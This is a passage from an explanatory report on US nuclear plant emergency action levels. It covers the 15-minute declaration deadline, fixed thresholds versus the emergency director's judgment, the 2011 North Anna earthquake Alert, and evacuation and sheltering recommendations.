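In December 2015 Don Johnson of the NRC asked whether to split HG1. One part would cover an attack that made fuel damage likely within four hours, and the other a loss of physical control over used fuel. Industry representatives replied that two emergency directors could disagree about whether damage was likely within four hours. They also said the main danger to a fuel pool was a hole that drained it quickly, whoever controlled the building. They suggested either tying the threshold to the barrier matrix and the pool's water level or deleting it.

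The NRC decided that plants could leave out HG1 because other thresholds covered the same events. This is convincing for the fuel pool, where the water-level thresholds apply whatever caused the water loss, but less so for the reactor. Of the three thresholds the agency listed for a loss of physical control, two lead only to a Site Area Emergency, and the third is the emergency director's judgment that the plant fits the definition of a General Emergency.

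Suppose attackers have seized the controls and staff can no longer operate the cooling systems, but the core is still covered with water. Under Revision 6, this is a General Emergency, but under Revision 7 it is a Site Area Emergency until the director judges that it meets the General Emergency definition or a threshold based on plant conditions or dose is met. The definition still mentions a loss of physical control, so a confident director should reach the same class, but a hesitant one may wait for instrument readings, causing the delay that the 2005 bulletin was meant to avoid.

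There is a case for waiting, however, because declaring early could start an evacuation that fills the roads police need when no radioactive release is under way.

### The 2026 security proposal

On June 23, 2026, the NRC proposed replacing many of its detailed security requirements with performance standards, which would give plants more freedom in how they comply (NRC, 2026). The announcement lists no change to the emergency thresholds. *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (Nuclear News, 2026) includes event notifications among the subjects covered, so the rules on reporting an attack to the NRC could change.

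The proposal could also affect the thresholds indirectly, because the guide uses the definitions of the owner-controlled and protected areas in each plant's security plan. If new rules led a plant to move its protected-area fence inward, an attack on the ground between the old and new fences would be an Alert instead of a Site Area Emergency, even though the wording of the EAL had not changed.

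## Declaring an emergency within fifteen minutes

Plants follow the same procedure whether a threshold concerns an attack, radiation dose or barrier damage. When an indication reaches the control room, the crew checks that it is real and compares it with the EALs. The emergency director then declares the highest emergency class whose threshold the plant has met. Federal regulations require every plant to be able to complete these steps within 15 minutes.

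### From an indication to a declaration

An indication can be an instrument reading, an alarm or a spoken report, such as a worker's call about a fire or an outside warning of severe weather. Operators then have to confirm that it is valid. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's standard, no doubt can remain about the instrument, the condition or the report. This is hard to achieve quickly if redundant gauges disagree.

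Control room operators are the first to use the EALs, and they may have other critical tasks and little help. NEI warns against relying on their memory to recognize that the plant has met a threshold, especially under stress. It suggests adding reminders to the plant's procedures, such as a note at the start of the procedure for a coolant leak. It advises against putting EAL references throughout the operating procedures, because keeping them up to date would take too much work.

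Later in an emergency, a manager in one of the plant's response centers may take over declaring the emergency class. This manager has more time and probably has advisers. Control room staff are still likely to notice a change in the plant first, and they can recommend a different class.

### How the deadline became law

In October 1985 the NRC sent plants a notice about timely declarations, which appears in its *Generic Communications for Emergency Preparedness and Response*. In August 1995 its staff published a position that set the figure of 15 minutes. According to the NRC's *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* (2011), they did so because some plants had failed to classify and declare a real event, and the staff had seen a lack of urgency in others. The staff considered 15 minutes a reasonable time to assess and classify an emergency, and judged that a delay of that length would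 have little effect on the response or on public safety.

The 1995 position was only guidance. The NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) made the deadline a regulation and also required plants to plan for hostile action. The NRC published the rule on November 23, and it took effect a month later. The agency was concerned about late declarations because the emergency class determines which people and equipment move into position. If the declaration is late, they may not be ready when the public needs protection.

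The regulation requires a plant to maintain the capability to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after its operators first have indications that the plant has exceeded an EAL. The crew must also declare the emergency promptly once it has identified the class. For example, a crew that identifies a General Emergency after four minutes may not delay the declaration for the remaining eleven.

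Some commenters on the draft rule wanted a looser deadline for Unusual Events. The NRC refused because a crew does not know the class until it has finished classifying, and an event can start in one of the higher classes. Classifying an event also takes the same work and the same people for all four classes.

The NRC (2026) has since proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor licensing rules, which would allow performance-based emergency planning for every type of reactor. Its July announcement lists no change to the declaration deadline.

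### When the clock starts

The 15 minutes begin when an indication that corresponds to an EAL first becomes available to any "plant operator", which NRC guidance defines as a staff member with the training and experience to judge whether the indication is valid and compare it with the EALs. A plant operator in this sense doesn't need an operator's license. Guards, chemists and radiation protection technicians don't count, because their job is to report problems to the control room. If a guard sees a fire at 14:00 and gets through to the control room at 14:03, the 15 minutes begin at 14:03.

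The fifteen minutes start when an indication is available, even if nobody has noticed it. If an alarm sounds and nobody looks at it for ten minutes, the crew has five minutes left. At Three Mile Island, the sump alarm came at 4:11 a.m. NRC inspectors later concluded that it completed one of the plant's conditions for a site emergency. If they were right, the present rule would have required a declaration by 4:26, about two and a half hours before the actual one.

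The 15 minutes include the time spent checking an indication and, if the person who declares emergencies is in another building, the time it takes to pass on the information. A crew whose gauges disagree therefore has to resolve the conflict within that time.

The few EALs that depend on an analysis, such as a dose assessment or a coolant sample, are an exception. For these, the clock starts when a result shows that the plant has exceeded the threshold. If a chemist draws a sample at 14:00 and the result arrives at 17:00, the declaration is due by 17:15. The NRC expects plants to do these analyses with "a reasonable sense of urgency" and to have the necessary experts on shift, but it sets no time limit for the analysis.

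This exception applies only if staff need the analysis to find out whether the plant has exceeded a numerical threshold. Time spent on a test that only confirms an alarm counts toward the 15 minutes. Otherwise a crew could restart the clock by ordering another test.

The clock stops when the emergency director declares the emergency. A separate 15-minute limit for notifying state and local authorities then begins.

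### Two clocks that run together

Many EALs require a condition to last for a certain time. Suppose an Alert requires a vent monitor to read above a threshold for 15 minutes, and the reading first exceeds that threshold at 14:00.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The reading exceeds the threshold, and both clocks start |
| 14:04 | An operator confirms the reading on a related instrument |
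| 14:08 | The crew finds the matching EAL, and the emergency director gets ready to declare |
| 14:15 | The reading is still too high, so the director declares an Alert |

The NRC's guidance states that the declaration process should run alongside the required duration. The crew therefore uses the waiting time to finish its assessment by 14:15, and does not have until 14:30 to declare. The wording of the regulation alone could support the later time, since the plant does not strictly exceed the EAL until 14:15.

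The duration also starts at the first indication, not when the crew confirms it. In the example, the operator's check at 14:04 confirms that the reading was already high at 14:00, so the duration starts at 14:00.

The NRC illustrates the rule with an EAL for a fire that staff do not put out within 15 minutes of detection. If the alarm sounds at 14:00 and the plant's fire brigade puts the fire out by 14:12, this EAL does not require a declaration. If the fire is still burning at 14:15, the shift manager must declare an emergency at the first opportunity, but may first finish a phone call already under way with the brigade.

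If the brigade reports at 14:05 that it cannot put the fire out, the NRC encourages the shift manager to declare immediately but does not require it. The Nuclear Energy Institute went further in Revision 6, advising directors not to wait once a condition seems likely to last long enough to meet the EAL. NEI removed that advice from the general instructions in Revision 7 because the notes attached to the EALs already cover it.

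### When a late declaration is acceptable

Because the regulation requires a capability, a declaration that takes longer than 15 minutes in a real emergency is not automatically a violation. The NRC may accept the delay if it meets all of these conditions:

- It had no significant effect on measures to protect the public.
- Staff were busy with something else that public safety required immediately, and delaying the declaration was the smaller risk.
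- The plant could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented the cause.
- State and local authorities did not lose the chance to act.

This lets an operator finish an urgent step to keep the core cool before turning to the EALs. It is less help to a plant that had too few people on shift, because its managers could have foreseen this. The NRC expects plants to have enough qualified staff, clear thresholds and good procedures to make declarations without interfering with operation.

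### Several thresholds at once, and lowering the class

The crew declares the highest class for which any EAL is met, even if the problems are at different reactors on the same site. If one reactor is at Alert and another is at Site Area Emergency, the crew declares a Site Area Emergency. If both are at Alert, it declares an Alert. This rule is easy to apply under pressure, but the class alone doesn't show that two reactors have problems.

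If the emergency director judges that the plant is about to meet a threshold, the crew should classify the event as if the plant had already met it. The Nuclear Energy Institute considers this particularly important for the higher emergency classes, because it gives officials more time to protect people.

A plant can lower its emergency class once the condition that required the highest class no longer exists and the plant has met its own requirements for the change. Under Revision 6, the crew can lower or end an Alert, or a Site Area Emergency that caused no long-term damage. After a General Emergency, or a Site Area Emergency with long-term damage, the plant ends the emergency and enters a recovery phase without moving down through the lower classes. Revision 7 leaves out the table of these steps because users did not find it useful.

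### Conditions that are over before the declaration

Some conditions last only seconds or minutes and may end before the crew has finished assessing them. Revision 6 addresses these cases.

| Case | Does the crew declare an emergency? |
|---|---|
| The plant briefly meets an EAL during a normal, expected response | No, if equipment works as expected and operators follow their procedures |
| An operator promptly corrects the condition before the declaration | No, not for that EAL |
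| An event, such as an earthquake, ends during the assessment | Yes |
| Planned work causes an expected condition that meets an EAL | No, if the work goes as planned and the plant stays within its license limits |
| Staff discover later that they missed an event that is now over | No, but the plant reports it to the NRC within one hour of the discovery |

The rule for events also covers a reactor that fails to shut down automatically, even if operators then shut it down by hand. This differs from the rule for corrected conditions because a failed automatic shutdown system is a sign of reduced safety even after the reactor is off, whereas low water may no longer be a threat once operators have restored the level. Revision 7 drops the separate section on short-lived events, which some users found potentially confusing, and covers its main points in the section on transient conditions.

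The exemption for planned work applies only while the work goes as planned. If technicians disconnect a power source for a test and the remaining source fails, the crew has to classify the plant's condition in the usual way.

The crew declares an emergency for an event that ends during the assessment, but not for one discovered after it has ended. If the crew feels an earthquake and confirms that it was strong enough to meet the EAL, it declares an Unusual Event even though the shaking has stopped. If an engineer reading the records a week later finds that the plant met an EAL for ten minutes, there is no longer an emergency to respond to, so the plant instead notifies the NRC, along with state and local agencies as agreed with them. If the condition still exists when staff discover it, the crew must declare.

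### Whether the correction rule rewards delay

The Nuclear Energy Institute gives an example of a condition corrected in time. A reactor fails to shut down automatically, and the pumps that should supply backup water to the steam generators do not start. The water level falls rapidly, and the plant can no longer remove enough heat. This potential loss of both the cladding and the coolant system would be a Site Area Emergency. An operator then starts the pumps by hand, as the emergency procedure requires, and restores cooling before the director has declared an emergency, so the crew classifies only the failed shutdown.

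Suppose the operator restores cooling six minutes after the plant meets the threshold. A director who finishes the assessment in four minutes will already have declared a Site Area Emergency, while one who takes eight minutes will declare a lower class for the same accident. The rule therefore rewards the slower assessment. After the slower assessment, the plant may not even have to report a missed Site Area Emergency to the NRC, because the guide treats the corrected condition as if it had never met the threshold.

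Once the crew recognizes that the plant has exceeded an EAL, the director must declare without using the rest of the 15 minutes to see whether repairs work. This is the main protection against abuse. Operators should keep trying to fix the problem, but a director who recognizes the Site Area Emergency after four minutes and holds off until the pumps start has broken the rule, even if only six minutes have passed. Repairs can fail, and the counties would then have lost time they needed to prepare.

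The fifteen-minute limit is hard to enforce because it depends on when the director recognized which emergency class applied. It may be unclear from a log whether the director was still checking a gauge or hoping for good news. Early in an event, the shift manager is often both the emergency director and the person overseeing the repair, so there may be nobody else who could tell.

NEI's reason for the correction rule is that the condition of the plant should justify any action to protect the public. This is a good reason not to declare a Site Area Emergency over a problem operators have already fixed, but it does not justify leaving the episode unreported. Plants could report every corrected condition to the NRC, with the times of the first indication and the repair. Inspectors could then check whether a crew's assessments tended to take longer when a quick repair was possible.

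## Fixed thresholds and the emergency director's judgment

With only fifteen minutes, a shift manager has little time to assess how serious an event is. The engineers who write the EALs do most of this assessment years earlier, and the crew compares the plant's condition with their list. This is fast, but the list will sometimes be wrong for a particular event. The emergency director can therefore also declare an emergency based on judgment, but can use that judgment only to add a declaration or raise its class.

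### The case for deciding in advance

Lawyers face a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), treated the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule means before anyone acts, while a court settles what a standard means afterward. A rule costs more to write, and a standard costs more each time somebody applies it. In simplified form, a rule is the cheaper choice when

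F < n × (S − R)

Here F is the extra cost of writing the rule, n is the number of times people apply it, S is the cost of applying the standard once, and R is the cost of applying the rule once.

By this reasoning, rules suit situations that come up often. Reactor emergencies are rare, which seems to favor a standard, but S is very large for a reactor because a slow or mistaken decision could leave people in the path of a release. Plants also share the cost of writing thresholds through the industry guide, and crews apply them in every drill. Fixed thresholds are therefore worth writing for accidents that engineers can foresee, but not for every event that might happen once in the life of the fleet.

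Research on stress supports deciding in advance. In *Decision Making Under Stress* (1987), Giora Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice problems and led some of them to expect electric shocks. Those students more often answered before looking at all the options and went through them less systematically. The results may not fully apply to reactor operators, because experience helps. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco found in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986) that fire commanders usually recognized a familiar kind of fire and acted without comparing alternatives. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein later argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that such intuition is reliable only where events follow regular patterns and people have had enough practice to learn them. Shift managers practice on simulators, but hardly any have been through a severe accident.

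Thresholds also make it harder to delay a declaration for bad reasons. Declaring an emergency means calling the state and dealing with reporters and NRC inspectors, so a manager may hope the problem will pass. If a gauge has crossed a written limit, the manager has to explain any delay, and an inspector can compare the time of the reading with the time of the declaration. If the only test were whether safety had dropped "substantially", the two would have to argue about what the manager should have thought.

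Different plants can quickly reach the same emergency classification, as they did after the earthquake near Mineral, Virginia, on August 23, 2011. Staff at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland felt it in the control room at 1:54 p.m. and declared an Unusual Event at 2:05, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 25, 2011* (2011). King (2011), in *EO Call monitoring notes for John Thorp/ Sher Bahadur Nighttime EO*, counted nine plants under an Unusual Event by the end of the afternoon, in addition to North Anna, which declared an Alert.

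Written thresholds can still be applied inconsistently. In comments on the draft of Revision 6, NRC staff complained that the guide's loose use of the term EAL had caused misunderstanding and "inconsistent application throughout the industry".

### What a fixed list gets wrong

The same earthquake led Calvert Cliffs to declare an Unusual Event, although both of its reactors stayed at full power. The plant ended the emergency ten hours later. An Unusual Event doesn't require the public to do anything, so this false alarm did little harm. A false alarm that led to an evacuation would do more harm, and the Nuclear Energy Institute tried to balance that risk against the danger of underestimating a threat.

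Many thresholds are also only a rough guide to the danger. Plants use a design figure, the operating basis earthquake, as a seismic threshold. At North Anna, engineers had simply set it at half of the larger earthquake that the plant must survive. Gene Grecheck, a vice president of the plant's owner, Dominion, said at the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 590th Meeting* (2012) that such figures cover how hard the ground shakes and at what frequencies, but not for how long, and that short shaking does much less damage.

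Another measure, cumulative absolute velocity, adds up the shaking over time. NRC guidance set the limit at 0.16. Surveys of past earthquakes had found no structural damage below that level, even to ordinary engineered buildings. North Anna measured about 0.17 in one direction. The plant was shut for more than eleven weeks while Dominion spent over 100,000 hours and $21 million on inspections and analysis, which found no functional damage to safety systems. Grecheck thought the exercise might have been different if the value had been 10% lower. With any fixed limit, a trivial difference in a reading near the limit can change the response completely.

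Events missing from the list are more dangerous. Revision 5 of NEI 99-01 had no threshold in the top two classes for the water level in a used fuel pool. A draining pool could still have reached those classes through a dose threshold or the director's judgment. The NRC staff asked for pool thresholds in the higher classes only after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, and Revision 6 added them.

### The judgment clause

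NEI 99-01 has an EAL in category H for unforeseen events. It appears once in each class, as HU7, HA7, HS7 and HG7 in Revision 6. The wording at North Anna in 2011 was typical. It covered any other conditions that the site emergency manager, the plant's emergency director, judged to "warrant declaration of an Alert" (McCree, 2011, *Augmented Inspection Charter to Evaluate Total Loss of Offsite Power*).

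For the director to declare an Alert, the event's effects or consequences must reasonably meet the definition of that class. The director has to believe that safety has dropped substantially or could do so, not merely feel alarmed. In Kaplow's terms, each class has a list of rules and one standard, which is its definition.

These definitions are broad, and Revision 6 adds more concrete "attributes" for each one. For example, an Alert includes an event that significantly reduces the margin before the cladding or coolant system is lost. Plants may use the attributes in training to explain why an event belongs in a class. However, the NRC staff has not endorsed them and does not let plants use them to justify a change to an EAL. A director who relies on judgment must still apply the official definition.

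The barrier tables have a similar provision. The director may judge that the cladding, the coolant system or the containment is lost or potentially lost even if none of the listed thresholds for that barrier has been met. The matrix then gives the class as usual. Suppose instruments show that both inner barriers are lost, and the director hears repeated, unexplained loud bangs from the containment. If the director judges the containment potentially lost, that judgment alone moves the plant from a Site Area Emergency to a General Emergency and can start an evacuation.

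### Judgment can raise the class but not lower it

If the plant has met an EAL, the crew declares the corresponding class. Even if the event looks harmless, the director cannot set the EAL aside. The guide's exceptions, such as planned work and conditions that operators correct before the declaration, are also written in advance.

With the classes numbered from 0 for no emergency to 4 for a General Emergency, the arrangement is:

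declared class = max(E, J)

E is the highest class for which the plant has met an EAL, and J is the class the director thinks fits the event. If either is 2 and the other is 1, the plant is in an Alert.

A director with poor judgment therefore cannot make the scheme miss more emergencies than the EALs would miss alone, as long as the crew applies the EALs correctly. A director with good judgment will catch some emergencies that the EALs leave out. The scheme also produces more false alarms, because the director can add them but never remove one. This tradeoff is worthwhile for the two lowest classes, where a false alarm mostly takes up staff time. It is harder to defend for a General Emergency, which may cause thousands of people to evacuate, though waiting for certainty is also most dangerous in that class.

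### Where discretion remains

In practice a director has more freedom than the formula suggests, because somebody has to decide whether the plant has really met an EAL. Under the guide, crews should act only on valid indications. Revision 5 put the word "valid" in individual EALs. Revision 6 removed it and made validity a general requirement, so the check still applies to every reading (NEI 2012). A crew that does not believe a gauge can leave E at zero without openly waiving anything. This is the main way for a reluctant crew to get around the asymmetry, and the fifteen-minute limit is the main protection against it.

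Deciding that a condition is imminent also takes judgment, but that judgment can only make a declaration earlier. Revision 6 defines an imminent condition as one in which the plant will meet an EAL within a relatively short time whatever the crew does to prevent it, but it doesn't specify a number of minutes. Two directors watching the same falling water level may therefore declare at different times, depending on how likely they think it is that a mechanic will get a pump started.

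### The Alert at North Anna

North Anna was about eleven miles from the center of the earthquake. Both reactors were at full power and shut down automatically. The plant lost its connection to the grid, and four diesel generators began powering the safety equipment.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| August 23, 1:51 p.m. | The magnitude 5.8 earthquake strikes |
| 2:03 p.m. | The plant declares an Alert on the shift manager's judgment |
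| 2:24 p.m. | The plant notifies the NRC |
| About 5:40 p.m. | Power from the grid returns |
| August 24, 11:16 a.m. | The plant lowers the Alert to an Unusual Event |
| 1:15 p.m. | The plant ends the emergency after inspecting its equipment |
| August 26, 1:40 p.m. | A first review of the seismic records suggests that the shaking exceeded the plant's design |

The generic thresholds would have led to a slower declaration. Losing the grid becomes an Unusual Event after 15 minutes, and the shift manager declared the Alert after 12. Revision 5 also had an Alert for shaking above the operating basis level, but a crew needed a seismic instrument to apply it. At North Anna, the seismic panel in the control room lost power for 8.2 seconds, according to an NRC engineer in *briefing at 7:30 am* (Thomas, 2011). Part of the equipment had no uninterruptible power supply and was off until the diesels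 took over, according to *NRC Notifies Nuclear Plant Owners of Seismic Equipment Issues During Earthquake* (2013), on Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire. The strong shaking lasted only one to three seconds, so the panel may have been without power for much of it.

Recorders elsewhere in the plant captured the motion on scratch plates and magnetic tape, but Thomas noted that the plant had to send these to California for a contractor to read. The first results therefore took three days.

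The official notices attribute the Alert to "significant seismic activity" and do not mention the panel, so they do not support the idea that the shift manager relied on judgment because the panel had failed. The manager had just felt the building shake, and the plant had lost grid power, which was reason enough to want help.

The early Alert soon proved useful. One of Unit 2's two diesel generators developed a coolant leak, and the crew had to shut it down. The plant then added a second Alert threshold, SA1.1, to its declaration. This probably corresponded to the generic Alert for a reactor with only one power source left. Because the first Alert was already in force, the plant did not have to wait for this threshold before calling in its emergency staff. The crew replaced the failed diesel with a backup generator kept for blackouts.

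The NRC estimated that an event like this had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of leading to core damage. That risk is small, but it was large enough for the agency to send a special inspection team. It also makes an Alert look reasonable, even though the safety systems were undamaged. A year later, the NRC's *The North Anna Earthquake* (2012) reported that inspectors had found the staff's response appropriate.

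The declaration was harder to explain than one based on a number. An NRC press release the next day said the plant had declared the Alert when it lost power from the grid, but the NRC notice about the seismic records said the declaration rested on the shift manager's judgment of the shaking. The special inspection team had orders to review whether the plant's declarations were timely and adequate. It could use recorded times to check timeliness, but it had to form its own opinion of the event to decide whether the Alert was adequate.

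Before restarting the reactors, Dominion installed a temporary seismic monitor with a battery that lasts more than 30 hours. The company also planned to add instructions for what to do when the panel's trouble alarm is lit, so that staff could determine whether the shaking had exceeded the operating basis level, according to Dominion's *Post-Earthquake Restart Readiness Determination Plan Status Update* (2011). Both changes make a future shift manager more likely to have a reading to use.

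### Staying in an emergency by choice

North Anna used its discretion again two days later, this time to prolong an emergency. After a magnitude 4.5 aftershock early on August 25, the plant declared an Unusual Event at 1:18 a.m. under its ordinary earthquake threshold. Although the shaking had stopped and the staff had found no damage, the plant decided to stay in the emergency until a reasonable time had passed without aftershocks, to avoid repeatedly leaving and re-entering it. The NRC's *HOO Highlight* (2011) records that the plant left the emergency on August 28 at 3:36 p.m., three and a half days after the declaration.

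This was sensible, since separate declarations would have inconvenienced the counties and given them little information. It also made the emergency class less informative, because for most of that time the class reflected what might happen next rather than the state of the plant.

### Whether judgment undoes consistency

The simplest objection to the judgment clause is that it brings back the differences between plants that EALs are supposed to remove. Another shift manager at North Anna could also have followed the guide by waiting until 2:06 to declare an Unusual Event for the loss of grid power, then moving to an Alert after the diesel failed.

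The objection has limited force because judgment matters only when the director thinks an event deserves a higher class than the EALs give it. Two plants with the same listed accident should still declare at least the same minimum class. On the afternoon of the earthquake, the one plant that relied on judgment was also the one where grid power was lost and both reactors shut down, so its higher class reflected a real difference. Without the judgment clause, all plants would treat an unlisted event the same way, but they might all wrongly declare no emergency.

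### Whether directors will use it

A director who declares an emergency on judgment has no measurement to cite if the alarm turns out to be false. The people most willing to use the judgment clause may also be those who need it least, because they would have noticed the trouble early anyway. A shift manager at North Anna used it within 12 minutes, but everyone in the building had felt the earthquake that prompted the declaration. A slow and puzzling accident like the one at Three Mile Island is a harder test, since the director must first suspect that something is wrong. Reluctance to declare is also hard to measure, because a director who considers declaring and decides against it may leave no record.

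Drills on events that fit no EAL can help directors get used to working from the class definitions. The industry can also leave less to judgment by turning past surprises into new thresholds, as it did with the fuel pools. For earthquakes, however, Revision 6 of the guide left more to judgment by removing the Alert for strong shaking alone and requiring signs that the event has affected safety equipment. If the same earthquake struck a plant using the current guide, the shift manager would still have to rely on judgment to declare an Alert before any such sign appeared.

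## From declaration to protecting the public

The same steps follow a declaration whether the emergency director relies on a written threshold or on judgment. The plant has 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, it must notify the NRC immediately afterward, and no later than an hour after the declaration. The remaining actions depend on the emergency class.

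| Class | Deadline after the declaration | Action |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 15 minutes | The plant notifies state and local authorities |
| All four | Right after that call, and within 1 hour | The plant notifies the NRC |
| Alert and higher | 1 hour | The plant starts a data link that sends its readings to the NRC |
| Alert and higher | As staff arrive | The plant calls in its emergency organization and opens its on-site response centers |
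| Site Area Emergency and higher | As staff arrive | The plant staffs all its centers and sends out monitoring teams; authorities put evacuation workers at their posts and update the public |
| General Emergency | 15 minutes, with the first notification | The plant recommends protective actions |
| General Emergency | About 15 minutes after the notification, as a goal | State or local officials decide what the public should do, then sound sirens and broadcast instructions |

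The emergency plan for the Hatch plant in Georgia, as Lochbaum described it in 2015, requires 26 people on shift, not counting many of the guards, and 17 more within an hour. They work in three centers. Engineers in one analyze the reactor's condition and advise the control room, repair crews work from another, and staff in the third calculate doses and handle field surveys.

The plant must also keep the NRC informed of any change of emergency class, the results of its assessments and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood".

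The NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025) traces the notification deadline to a 1975 risk study, in which a release could begin as little as 30 minutes after the start of an accident. A crew that took 15 minutes to declare an emergency and another 15 to call the state would use up all of that time before officials had made any decision. Newer studies suggest that more time would be available, and the NRC is considering whether its deadlines should reflect this.

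### What the plant recommends in a General Emergency

Plant staff recommend protective actions, but the governor or another responsible official decides whether to order them. Plant staff know the state of the reactor, and officials know about the roads, schools and weather. Officials also decide when people may return, even if plant staff have already ended the emergency.

The NRC's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness*, in a 2011 supplement, gives a standard first recommendation:

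- Everyone within 2 miles of the plant evacuates.
- People between 2 and 5 miles away in the downwind sectors stay indoors with the windows closed.
- Everyone else within 10 miles follows the news, gets ready to leave and stays off the roads.

A sector is a 22.5-degree slice of the compass. The recommendation includes the sector the wind is blowing toward and those next to it, usually three or four in all. With three sectors, the recommendation covers about 25 of the 314 square miles within 10 miles of the plant. In practice the area is larger, because planners use boundaries that residents can recognize, such as town lines.

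If the emergency continues, people sheltering downwind evacuate after those nearest the plant have had time to leave. This staged evacuation keeps roads clearer for the people most at risk and gives police time to set up traffic control. It also limits disruption if operators restore cooling before the second group leaves.

### An example with the wind from the southwest

In the earlier pipe-break example for the barrier matrix, the plant reaches a General Emergency threshold at 11:25. Suppose the crew declares the emergency at 11:30 and calls the state at 11:40. The wind is from the southwest, so the downwind sectors are north-northeast, northeast and east-northeast.

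Suppose also that about 80,000 people live within 10 miles of the plant, or 100 per square kilometer, the same density as a hypothetical site the NRC used to compare strategies. Engineers estimate that 90% of the people within 2 miles can leave in two hours.

| Time | Within 2 miles (3,300 people) | 2 to 5 miles downwind (3,200 people) | Rest of the 10-mile zone (75,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
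| 11:40 | Evacuate | Shelter | Monitor and prepare |
| 13:40, if the core still has no cooling | 90% should have left | Evacuate | Monitor and prepare |

The second recommendation depends on the evacuation-time estimate. The NRC uses the time needed to evacuate 90% of the population because the last 10% take disproportionately long, and waiting for them would increase the total dose to the public. It does not expect the shift crew to check whether the roads have cleared.

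If operators restored cooling at 13:00, the second evacuation might not be necessary. If the wind began blowing toward the east at 12:30, the plant would consider adding the east and east-southeast sectors. It should add them if it believes the containment may fail. If its calculations show that doses will stay below the EPA's protective action guides, it should not add them because of the wind alone.

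### When sheltering is better

A car gives its occupants no protection from a radioactive cloud. According to the table in Hatch's plan, a person in a wooden house receives 90% of the outdoor dose, and a person in its basement 60%. These reductions are modest, but a person who spends an hour in a house while the cloud passes still receives a smaller dose than one who spends three hours in traffic under it.

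The choice therefore depends on whether people can get away before the release arrives. For an accident in which the containment has already failed and the crew cannot cool the core, the NRC gives these limits:

| Area | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Within 2 miles | Evacuate if 90% can leave within 2 hours; otherwise shelter |
| 2 to 5 miles downwind | Evacuate if 90% can leave within 3 hours; otherwise shelter |
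| 5 to 10 miles downwind | Shelter, then evacuate when it is safer |

If the containment valves stick open in the pipe break example, the plant would use this table. If evacuating the area 2 to 5 miles downwind would take three and a half hours, the people there should shelter until the cloud has passed. They should then leave promptly, because radioactive material on the ground would continue to expose them.

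Other circumstances can change the advice. Sheltering may be safer during an armed attack or when snow has closed the roads. Evacuation can be preferable in still air or heavy rain.

Under the regulations, potassium iodide is a supplement to evacuation and sheltering. In states that hand out the tablets, the NRC wants residents to know that they should still be safe if they cannot find their tablets.

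### The 10-mile and 50-mile zones

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency plans* generally requires two emergency planning zones. Plans cover the immediate danger from a radioactive cloud within about 10 miles of the plant, and contaminated food and water within about 50 miles. The zone boundaries can follow roads, terrain and county lines.

A joint NRC and EPA task force proposed these distances in 1978, in a report called NUREG-0396. It gave four main reasons for the 10-mile zone, which an NRC presentation lists:

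- Doses from the accidents that plants are designed to withstand would stay below the protective action guides outside the zone.
- Doses from most core melts would also stay below them.
- Even the worst core melts would generally not cause immediately life-threatening doses outside it.
- Detailed plans for 10 miles would give officials a good base for expanding the response.

The zone is a compromise. The task force calculated that after a core melt, doses at 10 miles would still have about a 30% chance of exceeding the guides.

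The size of the larger zone depended mostly on the risk from contaminated milk. The task force expected officials to move dairy cows onto stored feed when the projected dose to an infant's thyroid reached about 1.5 rem. According to the NRC report, a zone of about 25 miles would have been enough under the existing guideline of 10 rem.

In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed dropping the fixed 50-mile zone and allowing smaller inner zones, but plans would still have to cover food and water. The agency argues that drones and digital mapping now let responders find contaminated areas without a zone drawn in advance.

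### Agreeing on the response and rehearsing it

Plants write their recommendation procedures with state and local officials, who can settle in advance how long traffic control will take to set up, or whether people should shelter during an attack. During an emergency, the shift crew follows the procedure and makes its recommendation without waiting to consult them. This avoids long telephone arguments like those of March 30, 1979.

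If the classes had no attached actions, officials would again have to work out whom to move, how far and when after a General Emergency was declared, and the lower classes would lose much of their value too. In a proof-of-concept study for the NRC that modeled two plant sites, the total dose to the population was consistently lower with a formal emergency program than with an improvised response. Local authorities carry out many evacuations successfully without approved plans, but most of these are for hazards that are easier to see than radiation.

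No US plant has declared a General Emergency since the current emergency classes came into use, according to NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*. Exercises are therefore the main evidence that the full response would work. Every plant holds a full-scale exercise every two years, with drills in the years between. FEMA evaluates the state and local response, and NRC inspectors evaluate the plant's. In an NRC licensing proceeding, FEMA's finding on whether off-site plans are adequate stands unless someone rebuts it.

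Lochbaum objects that these exercises include officials but not the public, even though residents are expected to know what to do when they hear the sirens. He also wants exercises in which the response spreads beyond 10 miles, or in which the federal government and the governor disagree about what to do. Practicing for a disagreement is particularly useful because the governor makes the decision under this scheme, but a federal agency can still publicly advise something else.

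### The cost of over-warning

An unnecessary evacuation can injure or kill people who were never in danger from radiation. Much of the harm can come later, when frail people spend weeks or months away from their homes and usual care, as happened in Japan after 2011. The NRC wrote in 2011 that evacuations are effective and that people are seldom hurt during them, but the studies behind that view looked mainly at the evacuation itself.

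In 2020 Thomas McKenna petitioned the NRC to require that protective actions in a General Emergency do more good than harm. He estimated that displacement following a declaration could cause 12 times as many deaths as the radiation from a representative accident, and 15 times as many among elderly people in care homes. The NRC replied in 2025 that such deaths are hard to estimate, but agreed that long displacement raises death rates among vulnerable people and might cause more deaths than the radiation. It did not accept that its guidance leads to excessive evacuations, but said it would consider McKenna's proposals in its rulemaking.

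Groups opposed to the petition feared it would weaken protection. They argued that planning should assume the worst accidents, and that sheltering is too risky for children and pregnant women.

McKenna's figures are not a good reason to declare emergencies later. Officials decide after the declaration how long people stay away, so shorter displacements would reduce the harm without giving up the early warning. Hospitals and nursing homes are the hardest case because moving their patients is dangerous even if they are away only briefly. It may often be better to shelter these patients first and prepare to move them.

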